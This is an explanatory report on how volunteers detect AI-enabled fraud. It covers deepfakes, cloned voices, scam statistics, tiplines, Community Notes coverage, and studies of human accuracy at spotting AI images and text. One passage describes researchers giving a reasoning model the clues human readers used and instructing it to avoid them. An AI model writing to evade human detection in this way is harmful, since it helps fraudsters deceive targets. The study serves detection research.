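# Volunteer Detection of AI-Enabled Fraud: Accuracy, Speed, Coverage and Manipulation

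## What AI-enabled fraud is and who volunteers to detect it

AI-enabled fraud is deception for gain in which generative AI makes the material or conducts the conversation. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, and fraudsters use it to produce more at lower cost. The tricks are mostly old. Swartz, Marwick and Larson, in *ScamGPT*, a primer on automated fraud, define a scam as a fraud whose victim willingly sends money or personal information because of a deception. AI-enabled fraud is a little broader because it also includes people who lie to get a job or to publish in a scientific journal.

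Unpaid people catch some AI-enabled fraud. They file reports, ask strangers on a forum whether a video is real, write and rate warnings on posts, and occasionally spend months on a single case. A volunteer system is any arrangement in which unpaid people report, judge or investigate suspicious items. It is one layer of detection among several. A reader may spot a fraud that an advertising platform's checks missed, and a bank's payment controls may stop one that fooled the reader.

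### The main forms

Deepfakes are falsified images or videos of real people, and some put celebrities into advertisements they never made. In 2023, videos of Elon Musk promoting a trading platform called Quantum AI circulated on Facebook. Swartz and colleagues write that the makers had dubbed a cloned voice over footage of Musk's podcast and conference appearances, and that people who "invested" saw fake balances they could never withdraw. Deepfakes also imitate people who are not famous. In *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*, an article from AARP, the American organisation for older people, the surgeon David Amron describes finding a Facebook video of himself selling a $50 cream for lipedema, a painful build-up of fat under the skin. Some of his own patients bought it.

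Fraudsters also use cloned voices in phone calls, where the caller sounds like a grandchild in trouble or a relative held at gunpoint and claims to need money at once. Similar frauds against companies cost more. An employee of the British design firm Arup transferred HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 15 payments after joining a video call with what looked and sounded like the firm's executives.

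In romance and investment scams, an operator befriends the target over weeks of conversation and then brings up an investment opportunity, often in cryptocurrency. Chatbots write and translate the messages, and according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), they let scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim.

Phishing messages appear to come from a bank, an employer or a government office, and are sent to get passwords or payments. AI has removed the bad spelling that used to give them away, and it can add details about the recipient. Fake shops take card numbers for goods that do not exist. Gilit Saporta of the software firm DoubleVerify says in Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* (2026) that AI has made websites so easy to build that fraudsters are running out of free domain names.

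Fake job applicants alter their voices, and sometimes their faces, in remote interviews. The FBI thinks the usual goal is access to the employer's computer network, which is why the direct losses look small. Fabricated research consists of papers with invented data, images or text. Researchers use these papers to get promotions or grants, and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship) charge fees for places on the author list.

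### Whether AI made it and whether it is a fraud

People who come across a suspicious item need to know whether it is a fraud, but they tend to ask whether AI made it. The answers often differ. Many honest businesses use AI for product pictures, voice-overs and advertising copy, and the AARP article about AI scams opens with a summary that generative AI helped to write and an editor checked. By contrast, a Californian named Sara Prior told Straight Arrow of paying $1,200 to a company that promised a meeting with the rapper Eminem. Nobody knows whether AI wrote the company's emails, and the answer wouldn't affect whether she was cheated.

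The experience of Ron O'Brien, a communications executive whom AARP interviewed, shows that recognising AI is different from recognising fraud. O'Brien applied for a $300,000-a-year job and realised during a text interview on WhatsApp that he was chatting with a chatbot. He continued to a half-hour telephone interview with a synthetic voice, in which he kept looking for mistakes and found none. It was reasonable to carry on, since he could infer little about whether the job existed from the fact that software was asking the questions. He became suspicious because the offer came so quickly: "Things like this don't happen in three days."

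Evidence of whether AI made an item may not show whether the item is fraudulent, and vice versa. Odd lighting or a flat voice can help show whether AI was used. Fraud depends on who is behind the item and what they want, and a provenance check (tracing the item to its source, for example by reverse image search) often reveals this faster than studying the picture. Serena Sullivan, a professor of cybersecurity, received an urgent email in her department chair's name asking for her phone number. Because it came from a Yahoo address instead of a university account, she could dismiss it without deciding whether AI had written it.

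For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults and asked those whose households had lost money to a scam in 2025 what the scam had involved. About 12% said AI or a deepfake. If they were right, a perfect detector of AI-made material would still miss seven in eight of these scams. Victims surely overlook some AI, as Gallup notes, but even if the true share were three times as high, the detector would miss nearly two thirds. It would also flag every honest advertiser who had used an image generator.

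### The official figures and why they undercount

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's reporting portal, began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025. It received 22,364 that year, or 2.2% of its 1,008,597 complaints. Reported losses from AI-related complaints were $893,346,472, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, about 71%. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments, was second at $30 million. Romance and similar confidence scams accounted for $19 million, and employment scams for nearly $13 million.

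The FBI tags a complaint "AI Related" when it refers to artificial intelligence. A loss is therefore counted only if the victim noticed or suspected AI and mentioned it in a complaint to the FBI. Total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, of which $632 million was tagged, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That inference is plausible but loose, since some of the gap must come from scams that did not use AI.

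The tag can also overcount AI-enabled fraud. A victim of "Quantum AI" would mention AI just by naming the platform, even if a person had made the advertisement. The 22,364 complaints also include some that are not fraud in the ordinary sense, such as 763 about harassment or stalking.

Under-reporting is the larger problem. Only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to either the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, or federal law enforcement. Most victims told somebody, usually their bank. Among those who told nobody, 75% doubted a report would get their money back, 64% doubted it would help stop future scams, and 58% said they were unsure where to report. Gallup estimates that 15.1 million adults lost money to scams in 2025. If the survey's 12% share for AI holds for all of them, roughly 1.8 million people lost money to what they believed was AI-enabled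 fraud, about eighty times the number of complaints the FBI tagged as involving AI.

Dollar losses are harder to estimate. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) arrives at $6.3 billion by multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1, but this is a guess at the order of magnitude. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had gone to law enforcement, so it scales up money by a ratio of people. In Gallup's data, federal authorities received reports of 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more and 3% of those under $125. Unreported scams therefore cost less on average, which makes the multiplier too big. But the 14% covers police of every kind, and fewer victims go to the FBI, which makes the multiplier too small. The estimate also doesn't account for people who complained without noticing the AI.

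Estimates of losses to all scams, with or without AI, are hardly more reliable. Gallup estimates that individuals lost $68 billion in 2025, while losses reported to the FTC that year were about $16 billion. The FTC's estimate for 2024, adjusted for under-reporting, is as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is almost three times Gallup's figure, and the different years and definitions come nowhere near explaining the gap.

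### Four kinds of volunteer system

A *report pool* collects individual reports, which analysts search for patterns that no single victim could see. The Better Business Bureau runs one, Scam Tracker, for the American and Canadian public. Microsoft researchers combined its records with those of AARP's fraud helpline, for a total of 531,000 reports. They found that scams victims identified as AI-enabled had increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025. Some of that rise may come from victims learning the word "deepfake", since the reports record what people believed had happened.

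On an *ask-the-crowd forum*, someone posts an item and strangers reply with their opinions. One example is r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge whether pictures and videos are AI-made, but not whether they are part of a fraud.

*Rated notes* are short warnings attached to the item itself, as in Community Notes on the social network X, where some contributors write the notes and others rate them.

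An *expert network* is a small group with specialist skills that works on hard cases. One example is the researchers who look for duplicated images and invented data in published papers and post their findings on PubPeer, a website for comments on scientific articles.

"Volunteer" only partly describes these systems, because unpaid people do much of the noticing and judging but paid staff usually control what happens next. People who file complaints with the FBI are unpaid, but staff analysts assign the crime type and adjust the loss. Trained fraud specialists answer AARP's helpline. The FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network draws on nearly 180 data sources, which The Spokesman-Review says include industry members and other government agencies as well as consumer groups. Forums depend on unpaid moderators, bots that filter posts, and the company that owns the site. X's engineers maintain the rule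 that determines which notes appear, and automated accounts called AI note writers now draft some of the notes that human contributors rate. Several of the best-known investigators of research fraud earn money from consulting or donations.

### How to measure a volunteer system

Suppose that 500 frauds are in circulation and that volunteers examine 1,000 items, of which 50 are frauds. The counts below are invented.

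| | Frauds | Genuine items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as fraud | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| All examined items | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Never examined | 450 | unknown | unknown |

*Recall* is the share of the fraudulent items examined that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are fraudulent, 40 of 135, or about 30%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of genuine items that the system flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of examined items that are fraudulent, 50 of 1,000, or 5%. *Coverage* is the share of all frauds in circulation that the system reaches a verdict on, 50 of 500, or 10%.

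Multiplying the 80% recall by the coverage shows that the volunteers have flagged only 8% of the frauds in circulation. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead. It is 89.5% in this example, but a system that cleared everything without looking would score 95%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

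If volunteers with the same skill (*r* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) work on a forum where half of the posted items are frauds, because people post only what already worries them, precision rises to 89%. If they check every advertisement on a platform where one in a hundred is a fraud, precision drops to 7%, and more than nine in ten warnings go to honest sellers. Precision measured on one system is therefore a poor guide to precision on another unless their base rates are close.

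### The path from suspicion to action

Every case has to pass through five steps. First, someone must see the item and have reason to pause over it. Second, that person or others must judge it. Third, enough of them must agree for the system to treat the judgement as a verdict, either through a formal vote or just through a run of similar replies. Fourth, the system must publish the verdict where potential victims or a responsible company will find it. Fifth, someone with the power to stop the fraud must act, as when a platform removes the advertisement, a hosting company takes down the site or a bank stops the payment. Losses compound across the steps, so if four fifths of cases survive each one, only about a third get through all five.

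A case can also move quickly through the early steps and then stall. Amron could judge the video of himself without a crowd or a detector because he knew he had never made it. He posted warnings on social media and went on the *Today* show, but by his account in the AARP article, it still took months to get the video taken down.

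## Which frauds volunteers get to see

Many AI-enabled frauds never get as far as Amron's did, because no volunteer ever sees them. A volunteer system's coverage is the product of four chances:

coverage = *v* × *n* × *s* × *p*

A fraud has a chance *v* of appearing where a volunteer could see it. If it does, there is a chance *n* that someone notices something is wrong, and a chance *s* that they then submit it. The system then has a chance *p* of reaching a verdict on the submission. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of 10,000 frauds would get through each step.

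| Step | Chance | Frauds remaining | Coverage if this chance alone were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears where volunteers can see it | 20% | 2,000 | 10% |
| Someone notices | 50% | 1,000 | 4% |
| Someone submits it | 40% | 400 | 5% |
| The system reaches a verdict | 50% | 200 | 4% |

Coverage in this example is 2%, and visibility limits it most. Even if volunteers noticed and submitted every fraud they could see, and the system ruled on all of them, coverage would reach only 20%. Volunteers have little control over visibility, because fraudsters and platforms decide where a fraud appears.

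The more people see a fraud, the more likely it is that someone will notice and submit it. If each viewer independently has a chance *q* of doing both, the chance that at least one of *m* viewers does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. If *q* is one in a thousand (also invented), an advertisement with 10,000 viewers is almost certain to get a report, one with 100 viewers has a 9.5% chance, and a private message with one reader has a 0.1% chance.

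A fraudster can therefore lower coverage without reaching fewer people. A hundred different advertisements with 100 viewers each reach as many people as one advertisement with 10,000. Volunteers will send in about ten reports either way, but those reports can cover at most ten of the hundred advertisements. Generative AI makes the hundred versions easy to produce. Real viewers aren't independent, and a fraudster who targets people likely to believe the offer lowers *q* further.

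### Public posts and paid advertisements

Frauds in public posts are the easiest for outsiders to examine. Anyone can read the replies, look through the account's history, search for the original of a picture and compare the post with others like it. Outsiders can also examine fabricated research, because people who want credit for a paper have to publish it.

Contributors on X and Meta's platforms can attach notes to public posts, but Meta's rules for the feature, *Community Notes*, exclude private posts, messages, events, Facebook Dating and Marketplace listings. Romance scammers are likely to use Dating, and sellers of nonexistent goods are likely to use Marketplace, so these exclusions probably matter more for fraud than for political falsehoods.

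Meta also excludes advertisements from notes. Contributors can put a warning under a celebrity deepfake that a fraudster posts on Facebook for free, but not under the same video if the fraudster pays Meta to show it as an advertisement. Social Media Today describes the exemption as part of an effort to reassure advertisers, who had seen the switch to notes hurt X's advertising business.

X's published rules have no such exemption. X tells contributors that they can leave notes "on any post", and its *What are Promoted Ads?* describes advertisements as ordinary posts that someone has paid to promote. The rule on notes does not mention advertisements, but together the two statements mean that a paid post can receive a note.

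A contributor is less certain to come across the advertisement. Advertisers on X can show a post to a chosen audience without it appearing on their profile page, so a contributor who doesn't resemble the intended victim may never see it. X says that people can generally find such a post by searching for it, but they have to know what to search for. People who do see the advertisement can reply to it like any other post or report it through X's advertisement form, which alerts the company but not other users.

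### Messages, phone calls, video calls and email

Outsiders can see a private message only after the recipient shows it to them. They can then often see the text, any pictures, the links, and the sender's number or username. A long romance or investment scam is harder to share because the evidence is spread over weeks of chat, and each message may look harmless on its own.

Phone calls leave volunteers less evidence. Unless someone recorded the call, a volunteer has only the target's memory of it and a number that the caller may have faked, and can't listen for signs of a cloned voice. Live video calls have the same problem, although a participant may have taken a screenshot. Other people on the call might notice the fraud, but in the Arup case the employee saw what appeared to be the firm's own executives.

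Email leaves the best record of any private channel. The recipient keeps the full text, the sender's address, the links and technical headers that show part of the message's route. Sullivan needed only the Yahoo address to dismiss the request for her phone number. But only she could have noticed it, and a colleague who received a similar email would have had to assess it from scratch.

In all these private channels, volunteers see a fraud only after its target has begun to doubt it. The people in most danger are still convinced, so they don't report it. Some report it after losing money, and their accounts may help the next target if the fraudster reuses the story. But on a public post, a stranger can warn that it is a fraud while the victim still believes the offer.

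### How tiplines open private messages to outsiders

A tipline lets people forward suspicious messages to a fact-checking organisation. On WhatsApp, the organisation runs an account that accepts text, pictures, video, audio and links. If it has already checked a claim, the user gets the answer immediately. The organisation has no access to the user's inbox and sees only what the user chooses to send.

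India was an early adopter of WhatsApp tiplines, where the public sends in messages for organisations to fact-check. PROTO, a startup that trains people in media skills, hosted the country's first official tipline during the 2019 general election, according to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025). At the end of 2019, several fact-checking organisations opened tiplines that ran continuously.

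Tiplines are better suited to checking claims than conversations. Fact-checkers can check a forwarded claim that a bank is giving away money, but the opening message of a romance scam may be just a friendly greeting, which contains no claim to check.

### Cofacts in Taiwan

Cofacts relies on volunteers to write replies as well as to submit dubious messages. The Taiwanese civic technology community g0v created it for LINE, a messaging app that has over 90% of the Taiwanese market according to Taiwan Insight's *The Bot Fighting Disinformation* (2022). A user adds the Cofacts chatbot as a contact and forwards a dubious message to it. The chatbot searches a database of messages that other people have sent in, and if a similar one already has a reply, it sends that reply automatically.

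A new message goes into a database that anyone can read. Any volunteer can log in, investigate and write a response for the user. Volunteers who disagree can each send their own reply, as Nieman Lab explains, and the user decides which to believe. One volunteer can answer alone, whereas Community Notes requires agreement between people who usually disagree. This should raise *p*, the chance that a submission gets processed, but reduce the checking each answer gets. Contradictory replies also do little to help someone who has to decide tonight whether to transfer money.

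By October 2022, Cofacts users had reported more than 87,000 suspicious messages and over 2,000 people had contributed, which is more than 40 messages for each contributor. Fewer people seem to write the replies. *Accelerating crowd-sourced fact-checking chatbot system*, a Cofacts funding application, refers to hundreds of unpaid volunteers and proposes paying people whose replies meet set standards.

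These totals don't show how many messages got an answer or how many concerned scams, the two numbers that matter most for coverage of fraud. Readers can calculate the first from Cofacts' open dataset, *line msg fact check tw*, which includes the number of replies to each message. The second depends on how one defines a scam, since a false health rumour that ends with a link to a shop could count as a scam or as medical misinformation.

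Volunteers have to divide their attention between scams and other rumours. *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19* (2021) draws on 210,221 suspicious messages that LINE users forwarded to one fact-checking bot between January and July 2020, or about 1,000 a day. The messages covered the pandemic and other topics. Even so, volunteers may reach material that professionals leave alone. *Crowd-sourced fact-checking fights misinformation in Taiwan* (2023) reports a Cornell comparison in which Cofacts often answered sooner than professional fact-checkers and dealt with different topics.

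One forwarded message can also help people who never use the chatbot, because they can look up the same message on the Cofacts website and find an existing reply. Code for All's *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* (2023) reports that in a single month, more than 500,000 people found Cofacts through its website and about 57,000 used the LINE bot. Some of the website's visitors were presumably just curious.

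Both the website and the chatbot's automatic replies depend on fraudsters sending similar messages to many people. The FBI describes chatbots that produce thousands of different-looking conversations. A search for similar messages can still work despite some rewording, but it has little to match when every target gets a different story. Targets may also hesitate to forward an intimate conversation to a database that anyone can read.

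### How unevenly contributors spread their attention

Volunteers may not check a post even when they can see it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 227,702 contributors wrote 1,614,743 notes on 1,016,673 posts in the first four years of Community Notes, to January 2025. That averages 1.6 notes per post, but a few posts attracted far more. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 drew 90 notes, none of which got enough agreement to appear.

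Ratings are even more concentrated. Mohammadi and colleagues fitted a curve in which the total number of ratings on a post's notes is about 46 × *k*^1.74, where *k* is the number of notes. A post with one note would get about 46 ratings, while a post with ten would get about 2,500, or more than five times as many per note. Earlier research they review found that contributors prefer to write about influential users with large followings. This preference doesn't help catch fraud, because a scammer can open a new account with no followers and pay for an audience or contact people directly.

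Among English-language notes, 105,206 concerned politics and government, 49,600 health and medicine, and 33,979 cryptocurrency and scams. Another 38,054 flagged synthetic or manipulated media, some of which may have been part of a fraud. These counts are rough because a language model sorted the notes into 42 categories, and in a test its label matched the majority choice of human annotators only 45.9% of the time.

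The number of people working on scams may be much smaller than those counts suggest. One account wrote 33,186 notes, more than any other contributor, consistently warning of impersonators and scams involving cryptocurrency and NFTs (digital collectibles). It always linked to the same security company's website, and its behaviour looks automated. If most of its notes are in the cryptocurrency and scams category, human volunteers wrote very few of the 33,979 notes there. Some of the account's notes may be in another category, but the total is still not good evidence of broad volunteer interest in fraud.

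Language also divides the contributors. They have written notes in 103 languages, with English the most common, but only about 16% of authors have written in more than one. The contributor who used the most languages, 17, still wrote 412 of their 500 notes in English. People targeted by scams in a language with few contributors therefore can't expect much help from the large English-speaking group. The study doesn't show how many notes in other languages concerned scams, because the researchers sorted only the English ones by topic.

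Only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever received a public warning, meaning a note that contributors rated helpful enough to publish. If *p* were 13.55% in the invented example at the start, coverage would fall from 2% to about 0.5%, and processing would replace visibility as the factor with the most room for improvement.

The figure for frauds could be higher or lower than 13.55%, which covers posts of every kind, including political ones on which the two sides will never agree and harmless ones that never needed a note. X also removes deleted posts and their notes from the public data. Scam posts are probably deleted more often than most, so the data may be missing some of the volunteers' successes.

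### Countries and languages outside Meta's programme

Meta publishes notes only in the United States. A post from abroad is eligible if people in the United States can see it. But a fake investment offer spreading in Kenya can get a note only if an American contributor comes across it, and Kenyans would not see the note. The feature works in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese.

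In late 2025 Meta asked the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its content decisions, which countries it should leave out as it expands Community Notes. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, recommends omitting countries with repressive human rights records and weak civil societies until Meta can show that it protects contributors' privacy. The Board would also omit countries that are in crisis or protracted conflict, have a history of large-scale disinformation networks, or face persistent obstacles to internet access.

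Elsewhere, the Board recommends that Meta delay introducing notes if it cannot support the languages people use, or if a major election is approaching and its safeguards are inadequate. It advises extreme caution in societies whose main divisions do not fit on a single axis, because Meta built its programme on X's scoring rule, which assumes they do.

These criteria are mostly about political harm, such as retaliation against contributors or propaganda that passes for consensus. Contributors are less likely to face police action for a note about a fake shop than for a note about a president. But Meta's programme handles both kinds of note, so a country without the programme gets no warnings about fake shops either.

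The Board also doubts that notes will cover much where Meta does introduce them. It cites Meta's September 2025 figure that about 6% of notes are published, against 8.3% on X. The 13.55% figure for X is higher because it is a share of posts rather than notes, and one post can have several proposed notes. Meta gave the Board other performance figures in confidence, and the opinion relies mainly on research about X.

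Meta's software may also reduce the number of frauds that contributors see. Users can request a note on a post, and contributors see these requests in a feed. If a classifier flags a post as probably breaking Meta's rules, Meta shows it less prominently in that feed while it awaits human review. Fraud breaks the rules, so likely scams should be among these posts. This matters mainly when Meta's reviewers are slow to remove a scam, because volunteers then have less chance to warn people in the meantime.

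Duplicate posts also limit what notes cover. By September 2026, after a year and a half in the United States, Meta's Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares this with the 49 million items that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. It attributes the difference mainly to the fact that software can copy a fact-checker's label to duplicates, while every copy of a post needs its own note.

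Meta's current rules contradict the last point, since they let contributors approve a note for identical or nearly identical posts in the same app. The comparison is also between a count of notes and a count of labelled items. Still, contributors must agree again to extend a note, and a note on a Facebook video does not carry over to the same video on Instagram.

The Board made one formal recommendation, that every six months during the initial expansion Meta share its criteria for choosing countries and show how it had applied them. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta said it was "implementing in part". It promised to update the Board on its progress and on any criteria it considered, but did not commit to the six-month schedule.

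In September Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. People there can sign up as contributors, but Meta will not publish any notes during the tests. The Oversight Board (2026) responded that its risk factors "certainly exist in some of the countries", but did not say which countries. It also said that Meta's first report had not arrived.

Meta plans to drop professional fact-checking in these countries if it launches notes there, though the Board has urged it not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking. The change could reduce coverage of fraud in particular, because Meta can refuse to run content as an advertisement after a fact-checker rates it false, but contributors cannot attach notes to advertisements.

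## How accurately people judge suspicious material, alone and in groups

Volunteers often misjudge suspicious items. Most recent tests ask people to tell AI-made pictures or text from genuine ones, not to recognise fraud, but the results matter for fraud too because the two questions can overlap. TechRadar's *I've spent a year watching Reddit users ask ‘is this AI?’* (2026) reports that users of r/isthisAI, a Reddit forum much like r/RealOrAI, have asked whether the person a relative is dating or the puppy they are about to buy exists.

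### Individuals judging pictures

In August 2024 about 12,500 people played an online game in which they saw 15 images and guessed whether each was real or AI-generated. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 of these guesses and found that 62% were right. Players recognised 63% of the AI images. The counts imply that they correctly identified about 59% of the real photographs and mistook the other four in ten or so for AI images. Two thirds of the images were AI-generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, better than the average player.

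Only three of the more than 1,000 images in the game had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs from the US National Archives. The one with the lowest success rate, 12.6%, shows American troops in Afghanistan near a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of a fast shutter.

Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. But they were right less than half the time about faces from generative adversarial networks, an older technique whose output looks like amateur snapshots, and about real photographs in which AI had replaced a single object. Both kinds of image would suit a fraudster. For example, a landlord would need roughly the second kind to fake damage to a flat. Roca and colleagues did not match the images for difficulty, so their results don't allow a fair ranking of the techniques.

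People did better in a larger experiment run by Matthew Groh of Northwestern University and his team. It had more than 50,000 participants, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*. The team's paper, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), reports that participants were right about 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs on average. Accuracy varied widely by image, from 32% to 99% for AI images and from 28% to 92% for real photographs. An extra finger can give an AI image away to nearly everyone, but a real photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real.

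The choice of images therefore explains much of the difference between studies. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately picked difficult ones, and 165 users were right 54% of the time after viewing each for about seven seconds. Fraudsters can also generate many pictures and use only the best, so people's accuracy against a careful fraudster will probably be closer to Pavão's result than to Groh's.

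Accuracy also depends on subject matter. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group judged everyday scenes and was right 69% of the time, while another judged more sensitive, high-stakes scenes and was right 60% of the time. The second group recognised only 40% of the AI images, which is worse than chance. A few worked examples raised accuracy from 42% to 56% on AI images and from 78% to 82% on real ones.

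The same researchers asked participants which answer they leaned towards when they couldn't decide. In the everyday group, 70% chose "AI". In the other group 89% did, even though that group had called most of the AI images real. People's own account of how suspicious they are therefore seems to be a poor guide to their mistakes.

There is less evidence about audio, which matters for cloned voices. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, mentions a large cross-country study in which people were often no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at identifying AI-generated images, audio and text.

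### Individuals judging text

Most people are bad at recognising AI-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate fragments of news on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings for machine-written and human-written fragments were almost the same for all six models tested, including small ones that anyone can download.

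The study is weaker than its sample size suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so perhaps 50 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing, and the study could easily have missed a real difference. The reported total is also inconsistent with the claim that each participant judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgements. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024.

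Its participants also became more accurate over the first 15 to 20 fragments, then less accurate after about 30, as they tired and increasingly answered "fake". This is relevant to volunteers who work through long queues, but fewer than a quarter of participants got that far, so the figure of 30 is only a rough guide.

Some people are much better than others at spotting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from publications such as the *New York Times* and half written by AI from the same headlines. Four readers who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. This was little better than chance, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five readers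 who often wrote or edited with AI flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones.

The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word, neutral tone or grammatical mistake, although people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed when everyone quoted in an article spoke in the same style.

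Russell and colleagues then made the task harder over four more rounds. They switched to a different model, had the AI articles paraphrased, switched to OpenAI's o1-pro (a reasoning model released during the study), and then gave o1-pro a list of the clues readers used to spot AI articles, with instructions to avoid them. Across all 300 articles, the majority verdict of the five experienced readers was wrong once.

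Individual readers were less consistent. One, who had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of those that avoided the listed clues. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round with Anthropic's Claude, a model that reader had never used. Skill at detecting text from one generation of AI may not carry over to the next, and readers may not notice when it doesn't.

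Five people are also too few to show that frequent AI users in general have this ability. The researchers found one excellent reader by chance and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. In work by Fiedler and Döpke, cited in *LLM or Human?* (2026), even experts did only slightly better than chance and had particular trouble with professional-level AI text. None of these tests used scam messages, which are often too short to contain many clues.

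In a December 2026 follow-up, *Frontier models need only one text*, the same research group tested AI models instead of people. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. A volunteer who wants to know whether AI wrote a long message can now do better by asking a chatbot than by asking most people. It is still unknown how the five readers would do against the models of 2026.

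### Why a majority can beat its members, and when it can't

The five readers did better together than any of them did alone. The classic explanation is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that *n* people, an odd number, choose between two answers, and that each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

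where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, *P* rises towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, *P* falls towards 0.

Take five people who are each right 66% of the time:

- All five are right: 0.66^5 = 0.125
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.66^4 × 0.34 = 0.323
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.66^3 × 0.34^2 = 0.332

These add up to 0.780, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. With 25 such people, it would be right about 95% of the time. This is the mathematical case for asking a crowd, since a majority vote among enough mediocre judges is usually right.

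By the same arithmetic, majority voting makes a group less accurate than its individual members when they are usually wrong. If each person has a 40% chance of recognising an AI image, as in the sensitive scenes above, a majority in a group of five will recognise it 32% of the time, and a majority in a group of 25 will 15% of the time.

The assumption that people make errors independently usually fails. It can fail even when they don't talk to each other, because a misleading item can fool them all in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person is right 80% of the time about seven items in ten, and 33% of the time about the other three, which are deceptive. Average accuracy is still 66%, but voting helps much less than it would if errors were independent.

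| People voting | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if three items in ten are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 5 | 78% | 72% |
| 25 | 95% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

In the last column, accuracy eventually falls slightly as the group grows. Extra voters correct the remaining errors on ordinary items, but they also eliminate the lucky successes on deceptive ones. Unanimity is weak evidence that the group is right here, because a big enough group will also agree strongly on its mistakes.

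The image experiments suggest that people's actual errors look more like this than like Condorcet's assumption. If 12.6% of players recognise a photograph as real, adding more players will not make the majority right. In *MiRAGeNews* (2024), three people judged each news item, a picture with a caption, and the majority vote correctly classified 97% of real items but only 45.8% of generated ones.

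The errors of Russell's readers were closer to independent. Given how often each reader was wrong, fully independent errors would have produced one or two wrong majorities in 300 articles, and there was one. The readers relied on different clues. One noticed that AI articles kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third on how the article flowed. When one reader's method stopped working on articles written by o1-pro, the other four outvoted that reader.

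Conversation is another source of shared errors. If the first reply to a post is "obviously AI, look at the hands", later readers will focus on the hands. Ten people who agree after reading that reply may provide little more evidence than the reply alone. But conversation also lets one person who notices something correct everyone else, which a silent vote can't do.

### The r/RealOrAI study

*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) examines how well a real community, r/RealOrAI, detects AI-generated media when its members can read each other's replies. It covers 7,945 posts and 288,277 comments up to April 2026. Nearly all the posts date from after May 2025, when the forum introduced a bot that keeps score.

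Members have to label each post "help" if they don't know whether the item is real and want an opinion, or "guess" if they know the answer and are testing the others. After 12 hours the bot publishes a score between 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) and 1 (everyone thinks AI made it). For guess posts, it also privately asks the author for the answer and then publishes it. Commenters therefore see each other's opinions during the first 12 hours, but not the score or the answer.

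Elmas treated those answers as correct. Of 898 guess posts, 329 had an answer, and 285 of these had enough comments for a score. The community's results below count a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI".

| | Called AI | Called real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 95 | 24 | 119 |
| Real | 55 | 111 | 166 |
| Total | 150 | 135 | 285 |

The community judged 206 posts correctly, or 72.3%. Calling every post real would have been right 58% of the time, so the members clearly had some skill. They caught 80% of the AI posts but also mistook 33% of the genuine ones for AI.

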